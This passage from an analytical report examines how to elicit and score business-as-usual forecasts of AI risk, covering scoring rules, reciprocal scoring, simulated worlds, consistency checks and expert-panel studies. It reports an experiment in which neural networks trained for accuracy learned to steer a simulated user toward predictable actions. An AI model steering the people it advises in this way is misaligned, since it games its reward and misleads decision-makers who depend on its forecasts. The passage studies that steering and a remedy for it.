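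Boeken and colleagues found a partial way around this for cases where one action is known to be clearly better than the rest. With utility and accuracy both measured from 0 to 1, the expert receives

utility + Δ × accuracy score

where Δ is smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions. In the example the gap is 0.86 − 0.76 = 0.10, so Δ could be 0.09. The expert can never gain enough from accuracy to justify recommending the worse action, but does best by giving an honest probability for the recommended one. The authorities have to know a minimum size for the gap beforehand, which is a lot to ask when they are consulting the expert because they don't know the risks.

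Neither version elicits a business-as-usual forecast. An expert who recommends a response has an incentive to forecast honestly what will happen with one, but reveals only that the outcome would be worse without it. The minister gets sound advice but does not learn that the risk without a response is 30%.

AI policy also has no single decision-maker who could give an expert a share of its utility, as a company can by paying in stock. Governments disagree about how to value lives, growth and military advantage, and an expert paid according to one country's welfare might recommend a race that leaves the others worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, nobody should be able to sell shares short, because a person who profits when things go badly, such as someone who has bet on an AI disaster, has a reason to give bad advice.

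Many AI forecasters have interests of their own, such as a job at a company that regulation would hurt or a role in a campaign for new laws. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely, in a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, which sets the payment so that payment and private benefit together add up to a proper score:

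payment = proper score − private benefit from the decision

The mayor therefore has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain. If the mayor knows this only roughly, the forecaster may still distort the forecast, but Boutilier derives limits on how much.

The rule works because moving the ceremony does not change the weather. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It scores a recommendation against an outside outcome, whether or not the decision-maker follows it, and this works only if the recommendation does not affect the outcome. A response to AI is supposed to change the risk, so neither method applies.

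### Scoring only the avoidable error

Forecasters are tempted to steer because their loss includes p(1 − p). Boeken and colleagues propose removing this term and scoring only the rest, (q − p)², which they call the divergence between the forecast and the true distribution. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering toward a branch that is easier to predict.

The organizer doesn't know p, but can estimate the divergence from repeated cases. If a branch occurs in n cases and a share p̂ of them end in harm, the estimate for that branch is

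(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1)

The subtraction corrects for the chance variation in p̂. The organizer averages the results over all cases, and a lower figure is better. Two cases per branch are enough for the estimate to be right on average. If the true risk is 30%:

| Cases that end in harm | Probability | Estimate for a forecast of 30% | Estimate for a forecast of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
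| One | 42% | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Both | 9% | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.01 |

The averages equal the squared errors of the two forecasts, 0 and 0.1². Individual scores vary widely, and the worse forecast gets the better score in two of the three rows, but a forecaster who cares about the expected score should still be honest. The formula is undefined for a single case because it divides zero by zero.

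In the first example of this section, this method stops exaggeration from improving the forecaster's expected score, but doesn't penalize it. An honest forecast leads to no response, reporting 40% leads to a response, and the expected divergence is zero in both cases. A forecaster with the slightest outside reason to want a response, such as a sincere belief that the authorities are too complacent, could therefore publish 40%, or 90%, without worsening their expected score. The score is strict about both branches only if both have some chance of occurring after every forecast.

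The cases also have to be separate draws from the same distribution, all made after the same forecast. This is possible for some common harms. An organizer could send 200 similar banks the same forecast, giving their risk of a large AI-assisted fraud in the next quarter with and without an extra check on payments. If some banks added the check and others didn't, for reasons unrelated to their exposure, both branches would have many cases. A forecast about a global catastrophe by 2030 has only one case, in one branch, so the organizer cannot calculate the score.

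### Making forecasters compete

Hudson keeps the ordinary scoring rule but gives each forecaster only the margin over the others:

score = own proper score − average proper score of the other forecasters

The scores add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the authorities toward an easier branch, everyone's proper score rises and the margin between forecasters stays the same.

Competition can also give forecasters a reason to expose a rival's exaggeration, depending on how the authorities use the forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both know that the risk is 30% without a response and 5% with one, and the authorities respond only if the lower of the two stated no-response risks reaches 40%. If both forecasters say 50%, the authorities respond and the forecasters tie. This joint exaggeration is unstable because either forecaster could switch to 30%. The authorities would then do nothing, the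 organizer would score the no-response forecasts, and the honest forecaster would expect to win by (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

Hudson proves the general version for two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. If the decision-maker judges each option by its most favorable forecast and picks the one that looks best, then in every equilibrium (a set of reports that no forecaster could gain by changing alone) the decision-maker chooses the option that is actually best, and every forecaster reports honestly on that option. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this property must be zero-sum, and concludes that honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident in AI systems trained for accuracy.

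A small experiment supports this. Hudson trained neural networks to predict the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user, who then chose an action based on the predictions. Networks trained only for accuracy learned to steer the user toward predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit stopped improving. When a network competed against a copy of itself, its accuracy and the user's benefit both kept rising. Competition also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. The setting was artificial, and Hudson wants tests on real data.

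The guarantee is much weaker for the option that the decision-maker rejects. Suppose the true no-response risk is 60%, so the authorities should respond, and both forecasters state at least 40%. The authorities respond, and the forecasters tie whatever their exact figures. The only check on either forecaster is that the rival could state just below 40%, prevent the response and have the no-response forecasts scored. The rival's forecast would then be wrong by 20 points, so the rival would win only if the other forecaster were wrong by more. Any stated risk from 40% to 80% is therefore stable. The authorities make the right decision, but the business-as-usual forecast could be up to 20 points off in either direction.

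A decision-maker can get better forecasts of rejected options by occasionally choosing at random. Hudson shows that competition makes this safer, because the decision-maker can randomize among only the tolerable options. For AI, however, the forecast is about doing nothing to address a serious danger, which is a terrible option that this safer randomization would exclude.

The assumption that forecasters have the same information is a further problem. Suppose the true no-response risk is 50%, which one forecaster knows, while the other believes it is 30%. If the authorities go by the lower figure, they will follow the less informed forecaster and do nothing. If they go by the average, honest reports produce 40%, which triggers a response, and the forecasters tie. The informed forecaster then has a reason to understate the risk. Reporting 49% lowers the average to 39.5%, so the authorities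 do nothing and the informed forecaster expects to win by almost 0.04. Hudson names the assumption of shared information as the main theoretical gap, although the networks in the experiment stayed honest when their predictions differed somewhat.

### The guarantee that survives

The question "How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2030 if nobody responds?" has one outcome, and the many governments and companies that decide whether to respond will not choose at random. An organizer can still use the ordinary Brier score by keeping the forecasts secret until the deadline so that they influence nobody, but then ministers cannot use them. The anonymous averages in the Delphi study give nearly the same protection, which a small, prominent panel lacks.

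Even in that case, a competing forecaster who reports the true risk in both branches expects a proper score at least as good as any rival's, whichever branch occurs. This holds for a single question, without randomization, and no matter who decides on the response or how. It requires only that the forecasters cannot change the risk within a branch and that rivals know no more about that risk than the forecaster does. If the response depends on the danger itself, the "true risk" is the observational one.

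So an organizer can promise forecasters that honesty about the no-response risk won't put them at a disadvantage. This doesn't let the organizer assure the minister that they were honest, because once a response happens, a forecaster who carefully estimated 30% gets the same score as one who carelessly said 60%.

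## What can stand in for the outcome that never arrives

A forecast of what will happen without a response is void once someone responds, so an organizer who still wants to reward careful work has to score something other than the outcome. Researchers have tried scoring forecasters on their agreement with other skilled forecasters, their accuracy in a simulated world, and the consistency of their own answers.

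### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will forecast. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a version in which people with strong track records form two teams that do not communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

An organizer can ask for the interventional conditional directly because the payment does not depend on the outcome. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked how many Americans would die of Covid-19 if the government imposed a mask mandate immediately and all else stayed equal. Decision selection bias would have distorted the price of a called-off bet on the same mandate.

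Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all guess zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modeling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if the others know that one of the three always does the careful modeling, they can match that person only by doing it too. This assumes that everyone who does the modeling arrives at the same number.

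A more general model gives each forecaster two motives, to be right and to win the prize. Let f be the forecast, θ the truth and m the average forecast of the others. The forecaster wants to minimize

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)²

where α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The best report is an average of what the forecaster expects θ and m to be, weighted by α and π. Karger and colleagues assume that everyone's information is unbiased, so the two expectations coincide and honesty is the best policy.

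The rule rewards agreement with the other forecasters whether or not they are right, so a forecaster who thinks they are wrong has a reason to misreport. Suppose the interventional risk is 15%, as in the four-variable example, but one forecaster expects the others to misread the question and give the observational 6%. If this forecaster cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, the best report is (15% + 3 × 6%) / 4 = 8.25%. A forecaster who cares only about the prize should report 6%.

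Large teams help if the forecaster has found a fact that others might miss. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams don't help with a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. For example, a forecast from the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize Problems that year. If two teams share this tendency, reciprocal scoring rewards both for forecasts that are too low.

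### Does agreement track accuracy?

The main evidence comes from an experiment that Karger and colleagues ran in June 2021 on questions that did resolve. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for bonuses for predicting close to the actual outcomes, and another for predicting close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. A control group could win the same bonuses by lottery. The table gives each group's typical error, where lower is better and zero is the control group's mean.

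| Group | Error of central forecast | Error of full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the central forecasts and slightly worse on the full range. Both beat the control group.

This is good evidence that people work about as hard to predict experts as to predict the truth. But the superforecasters they were predicting were themselves competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes. With a no-response forecast, neither team can be scored against an outcome. The experiment does not show that two teams who only predict each other would stay close to the truth, especially on a question about 2030 instead of the end of the month.

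The Covid policy study had that harder design. Two teams, with 22 forecasters in total, estimated the effects of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The teams' rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.83, but this is only modest support for the rankings because the scoring rule rewards agreement. Later research supported the forecasters' estimate that banning large gatherings had little effect, but found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy.

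The study also included baseline forecasts that assumed no sudden change of policy, which Karger and colleagues could compare with actual deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the country had recorded nearly three times that many deaths by the end of September. A forecaster who had correctly predicted 379,000 for 2020 would have earned less than one who predicted 280,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

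### The 2022 tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argued for using reciprocal scoring on existential risk, where feedback on accuracy is slow. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament adopted it that year for all questions about dates after 2030. The 169 participants gave their own forecasts and, separately, predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only their predictions about these two groups counted toward the reciprocal score, so participants could hold an unusual view without being penalized, but the score also gave them no direct reason to be careful about their own forecasts.

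Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks, as Hadshar set out in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| AI outcome by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top-scoring fifth | All AI experts | Top-scoring fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

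If reciprocal scores track long-range accuracy, the lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar notes that the scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but there is little evidence about long-range ones. The top-scoring fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts, so the score may partly measure how well they know each other's opinions.

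### Replaying a simulated world

A simulation can supply the missing outcome itself, but only for an artificial world. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, a research program for the US intelligence agencies, studied claims about what would have happened if circumstances had been different. After an intelligence failure, for example, a review may conclude that analysts would have avoided it by double-checking their assumptions. Nobody can rerun history to check this, so IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations instead.

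The Forecasting Research Institute now does something similar for AI forecasters with Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gives a forecaster a report of about 300 lines on the state of a game at turn 60. The forecaster then predicts, for instance, whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To test an interventional forecast, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, let the game continue and score the forecast against the result.

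This gives P(Y | do(X)) an outcome anyone can check. An organizer can also rerun the same position many times with different random numbers. If a catastrophe follows in 150 of 1,000 reruns with the response blocked, the interventional risk is 15%, give or take about a percentage point. A forecast of 6%, the observational risk, would be clearly wrong.

In the first trials, Lee and colleagues either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Telling the nine AI models in the main comparison about the change moved each model's forecasts closer, on average, to what happened in the altered game. But forecasts can improve in this way and still be inaccurate. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier loss of 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing. With the republic condition, its loss was 0.360, worse than the 0.25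 it would have got by always answering 50%.

The models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. By the last turns, about half of the treasuries had fallen below one model's 10th-percentile forecast. This matters for AI risk because real catastrophes are too rare to reveal such overconfidence, while a simulation can produce as many as the organizer likes.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real politics. Karger and colleagues mention that superforecasters, who were chosen for predicting real events, were also well calibrated on simulations of complex social systems. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 across 30 AI models between accuracy in Freeciv and accuracy on ForecastBench, the Institute's benchmark of real-world questions. The correlation was 0.63 for Freeciv questions 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 for questions 150 turns ahead. These figures are for ordinary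 questions, and there is no equivalent for interventional ones because their real-world outcomes can rarely be observed.

Alexander suggests that AI's level of performance in Freeciv need not carry over to other settings, as long as the gaps between types of question do. If AI is much worse at causal questions than at ordinary ones in Freeciv, the same may be true elsewhere. Randomized trials of ordinary policies could test this on a small scale, since they show what happens after a real intervention. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses simulators for similar reasons, testing whether forecasts of data series respond correctly when someone changes an input.

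Freeciv leaves out some of the hardest parts of a business-as-usual forecast. Its rules are fixed and its computer-controlled players follow fixed strategies, so they do not react to forecasts. They also do not revise their beliefs about a government that has changed, as real AI companies would after several unanswered warnings. Skill at forecasting an edited saved game is therefore more relevant to a short, well-specified failure to respond than to years of inaction that everyone can see.

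### Consistency checks

An organizer can also check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other, without waiting for any outcome or building a simulation. One such check is whether the answers satisfy the accounting identity linking the overall risk to the risks with and without a response. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) applied ten consistency checks to AI models from 2024.

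Inconsistency in a set of forecasts can be measured by the guaranteed loss that an opponent could inflict by betting against them. An example of such an inconsistency is giving both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency.

One of their checks, applied to a no-response forecast, would be

P(Y and no R) = P(no R) × P(Y | no R)

Models that broke this rule less also forecast better. The correlation between violations and Brier loss was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Surprisingly, violations of the accounting identity correlated only weakly with Brier loss, at 0.20 and −0.11. The comparison covered only about a dozen versions of the models, and Paleka and colleagues caution that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

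The correlation between consistency and accuracy could also disappear once someone rewards consistency, because a forecaster can satisfy the accounting identity perfectly by answering 50% to every question. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove one kind of contradiction, those contradictions became rarer, but the forecasts did not become reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

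Later work also suggests that coherence and accuracy do not always go together. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which used stock market questions, found that models differed more in coherence than in accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also reduced its contradictions, which the training did not target. Training a model to forecast may therefore improve its consistency more than enforcing consistency would improve its forecasts.

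The consistency of current models seems to depend on how people question them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple checks that compared their probabilities for different outcomes of the same event. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls incoherence "the rule rather than the exception" when people ask a model about each event separately. An organizer is therefore more likely to detect confusion by asking related questions separately.

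Business-as-usual forecasts have a more basic limit. The less likely the condition is, the less the forecaster's other answers restrict the number the organizer wants to check. Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk at 5% and the chance of no response at 1%. The risk without a response could then be anything from zero to 100%. If the forecaster says zero, the risk with a response has to be 5.05%, and if they say 100%, it has to be 4.04%. Both sets of answers are consistent.

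### AI forecasters on ordinary questions

AI systems can answer thousands of related questions at little cost, and by 2026 they were roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary ones. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. In a Metaculus tournament earlier that year, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the best AI team by 1.25 points per question, too little to rule out luck. Each point means the winning team gave roughly 1% more probability to what happened. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

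Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes ForecastBench for comparing new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

A more important criticism for business-as-usual forecasts is that ForecastBench scores may depend heavily on market prices. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters usually see the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries and found that none demonstrably beat the price they had seen, after allowing for the number of tests. The Institute also runs simple baseline models with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating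 the price would have scored about 71. More elaborate AI systems that do their own research may depend less on the price. But on a no-response question, forecasters have either no market price to start from or one distorted by decision selection bias.

### AI forecasters on conditional and causal questions

Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether AI's skill at ordinary questions extended to conditional ones. Alexander reports that the AI systems did significantly worse on the conditional ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what those questions were asking. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) divides answering a counterfactual question into two steps: recognizing that the question is about a changed world, and working out what follows in that world. A model can fail at the first step even if it knows a great deal about the subject.

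Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 expected gradual improvement instead of a sudden jump. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. The Institute was working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within months.

Even an AI that answered conditional questions perfectly would give only the observational conditional. The experts suggested to Alexander that AI could build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. It would list everything that might influence both the response and the outcome, estimate the risk with and without a response for each combination of those factors, and compare the two estimates. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI. At least one company is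 already trying something like this, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

In the four-variable example, the method recovers the interventional 15% if the warning is on the list. But if the warning is a confidential test result that the forecaster doesn't know exists, splitting the futures by ten other factors unrelated to the danger would still give 6%. The method assumes that the list includes every important common cause, and the forecaster couldn't tell from the resulting numbers if one were missing.

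Adding more factors can also make the comparison less accurate. Suppose new safety laws work only by making companies delay their releases. If the forecaster adds these delays to the list and compares futures with the same release dates, the laws will appear to do nothing. The forecaster needs a causal model of AI policy to tell which factors come before the response and which are effects of it.

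No one can check most of the individual estimates either, because only one of the 1,024 combinations will occur, and some of the most important, such as several public accidents with no response, are very unlikely to. An AI that underestimates the danger in every combination will also underestimate the average danger. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a related design for a safer AI system, in which the AI can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible hidden explanations, and training penalizes inconsistencies. Agreement between the two answers would be a useful consistency check, but both could leave out the same explanation.

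Simulated worlds are the most direct way to test the method, because an organizer can hide a common cause in the game and see whether the AI lists it. Reciprocal scoring is less promising here. Two teams of copies of the same model would agree almost perfectly however wrong they were, and even different models may learn from much the same text. On ForecastBench, Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. Teams could earn excellent reciprocal scores just by starting from that price.

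## AI risk studies that forecast the response as well as the harm

A researcher can split a business-as-usual question into narrower ones about a trigger (an alarming event), the response to it, and the harm. An organizer can often score the trigger and response questions within a few years, even if the harm never occurs. The four-variable example needs seven probabilities: one for a warning, two for a response (with and without a warning), and four for a catastrophe (one for each combination of warning and response). With all seven, a reader can calculate the observational 6.0%, the interventional 15%, and the 38.7% after an ignored warning, without guessing which one the forecasters meant. Several AI risk studies have collected some of these probabilities, but which ones are missing varies by study.

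### Biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then asked how the answer would change if AI models reached certain abilities by early 2026, and how it would change again with safeguards. These are some of the experts' median answers:

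| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The Virology Capabilities Test, in the second row, measures the ability to work out why a laboratory experiment has failed. The last row combines several safeguards. AI companies keep their leading models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. These safeguards cut the 1.25% in the influenza scenario to 0.4%. The study's abstract gives the 0.4% close to the 1.5%, so a reader could easily mistake 1.5% for the starting figure.

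The 1.25% looks like a business-as-usual forecast, but its condition describes only what AI can do. An expert who thought that governments would probably demand screening in such a world could have allowed for that. Let s be the chance of the full package in the influenza scenario and x the risk without it. Then

1.25% = s × 0.4% + (1 − s) × x

x is 1.25% if s is zero, about 1.5% if s is 20%, and 2.1% if s is 50%. Group medians need not obey this equation exactly, but it shows the direction of the error. If the safeguards help, the risk without them is at least 1.25%. Some experts may have meant their first estimate as the risk before any safeguards, since they then adjusted it for the package. The published medians don't show how many did.

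Most of the experts thought the trigger, AI matching the virologists, would not come until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, and the biosecurity organization SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same kind of error in many forecasts of AI from the previous 18 months, with superforecasters among the worst.

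The experts should not necessarily have moved straight from 0.3% to 1.5%. Their own numbers imply that they gave this trigger less than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Someone who considers a result that unlikely would expect AI to have advanced in many other ways too if it happened, and the 1.5% reflects all of those advances. AI may instead have passed early because the test was easier for language models than virologists expected, in which case the result is weaker evidence of danger.

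A better trigger would measure the danger more directly. In 2025 the organization Active Site ran a randomized trial of how much access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that this risk would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful.

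The observational conditional fits this question. A trial result reveals how dangerous AI is without making it more dangerous, so a minister who reads the result wants to know what it is evidence of. The trial also resolves within months, so an organizer can score forecasts about one link between AI and an epidemic even though the epidemic will probably never happen.

### The expert panel's three questions

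The Institute also runs a standing panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a group of 339 experts who answer a new set of questions every month. In the ninth set, from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a trigger, a response and a harm:

- The trigger was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050.
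- The response was the same restriction on an AI system's initial release that the June directive narrowly failed to count as. The median expert gave it a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.
- The harm was a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

For the last question, the experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Slow progress means that AI is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median forecasts were:

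| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No condition | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These figures pass the minimum test of coherence. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in 2025 the panel's average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for something in between. An overall risk of 2% by 2050 then implies a risk of about 1.2% in the middle case, which lies between the risks in the other two.

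The panel answered the three questions separately, so it did not forecast how likely a restriction is after a harmful event, or how likely a catastrophe is without a restriction. A reader can work out a little of this from the published numbers. The experts gave a 62% chance of a harmful event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens by then, happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 16% by 2031. Even if every such event led straight to a restriction, that would explain at most 16 points of the 50% chance of a restriction by 2030. At least 34 points must come from futures where a government acts before AI has done any harm on that scale.

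In their written reasons, the experts who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and the enforcement powers that the EU would gain in August 2026. They took Anthropic's decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Neither reason depends on a major accident, so a clause such as "if there is no major accident" would leave most of the expected government response in place.

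Experts who expected a late restriction thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI instead of blocking releases. If they are right, in many futures without a government restriction, companies will already have held back their most dangerous models. The risk "if no government restricts a release" would then be low partly because of another response.

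### Why a forecast about capability includes the response

The experts' estimate of the risk by 2050 rises from 1% to 5% if AI progress is rapid. That condition fixes only what AI can do by 2030. Governments, companies and the public could still react, and would probably react differently to rapid progress than to slow progress, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that rapid progress makes AI itself five times as dangerous.

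The experts gave reasons why rapid progress could either raise or lower the risk. Both optimists and pessimists thought it would leave less time to adapt. Some also expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, and rapid progress might produce more of them. The published figures do not show which effect the experts thought was larger.

To see how much it matters, suppose that a response removes four-fifths of the risk and has a 50% chance of happening under slow progress. Suppose also that, at either speed, the response is unrelated to any other cause of danger. The slow-progress forecast of 1% then implies a risk of 1.7% without a response. The risk under rapid progress depends on how likely a response is there:

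| Chance of a response under rapid progress | Risk without a response under rapid progress | Compared with slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4% | 3.3 times as high |
| 50% | 8.3% | 5 times as high |
| 90% | 17.9% | 10.7 times as high |

All three rows are consistent with the published 1% and 5%. In the first, much of the fivefold increase comes from governments failing to keep up. In the last, rapid progress is far more dangerous than the published figures suggest, but governments nearly always respond to it. A minister who believed the first row would want to speed up lawmaking, while one who believed the last would want to make sure the expected response happened.

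The panel could tell these cases apart by also asking each expert, for each speed, how likely a specified response is and how high the risk would be if someone blocked that response. These questions would double the length of an already difficult survey, but they would supply the missing business-as-usual forecast.

### The 2023 workshop

A small workshop in 2023 came closer to asking about the whole chain. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, brought together about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists for two days. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, explains that most questions took one of two forms. They asked how likely a policy was with and without an intermediate development such as a warning, or how likely a more dangerous development was with and without a policy.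 These are some of the median forecasts:

| Forecast | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on computing power for training AI by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% |
| | It does not | 10% |
| AI agents improve themselves | No API restrictions | 90% |
| | API restrictions | 67% |
| | API restrictions and export controls | 60% |

An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. The idea was to stop AI agents from using the API to call themselves repeatedly and improve the software around them. Export controls would make it illegal to publish models above a certain level of power.

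Participants gave API restrictions only a 7% chance by 2027. The all-things-considered forecast of self-improvement is therefore 0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90%, or 88%, compared with a business-as-usual forecast of 90%. When a response is this unlikely, it hardly matters which forecast is meant. The distinction becomes important as governments grow more active, so question wording that was good enough in 2023 could be misleading by 2026.

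Aldred treats the drop from 90% to 67% as a reason to promote API restrictions, if self-improving agents are a serious worry. This treats a correlation as the policy's effect. The workshop's forecasts suggest that the drop understates that effect. If alarming events make restrictions more likely, as participants thought, restrictions would be most common in futures where agents were already close to improving themselves.

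A reader also can't join the two halves of the chain, because the first concerns limits on computing power and the second concerns API restrictions. Nobody forecast how a warning would affect the chance of API restrictions, or how limits on computing power would affect self-improvement. The exact numbers would be unreliable anyway, because only five or six people answered a typical question.

The workshop's definition of a warning already includes a mild response. It counted a disaster as a "moderate catastrophe" only if it led a head of state or senior minister from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants gave this an 80% chance by 2030. Under this definition, "the risk if there is a moderate catastrophe and nobody reacts" is a contradiction. Defining a warning by deaths or financial losses, as the expert panel did, avoids this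 problem.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Estimating a full set of probabilities for even one trigger and one response takes a lot of work, so researchers need a way to choose which triggers and responses to study. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters what would change their minds about human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the interview answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction.

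The resulting score, called value of information, is high if an event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. A simple version of such a measure uses the Brier score. For an event E and an outcome Y, the value of learning whether E happens is

P(E) × (P(Y | E) − P(Y))² + P(not E) × (P(Y | not E) − P(Y))²

An event's value is the amount by which the forecaster expects their Brier loss to fall if they learn whether the event happened. The maximum is P(Y) × (1 − P(Y)), the value of learning the outcome Y itself, so researchers can express any event's value as a percentage of that maximum.

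In the study, questions from the interviews that resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34% of the maximum, asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Manifold's near-extinction market includes a version of this question. A platform question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%. The ranking is tentative because only eight people supplied the forecasts, and they made some of them very quickly.

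It would be a mistake to infer that restrictions on computing power hardly affect the risk. Applying the formula above to the four-variable example shows why:

| What the forecaster learns | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Whether there is a warning | 1.7% |
| Whether anyone responds | 0.006% |
| Whether a warning goes unanswered | 5.9% |

In that example, a response cuts the risk from 15% to 3%, but learning that a response has happened has almost no value under this measure, because people respond mainly when there is danger. The measure is useful for deciding which events to watch, but a government choosing a policy needs to know the policy's effect.

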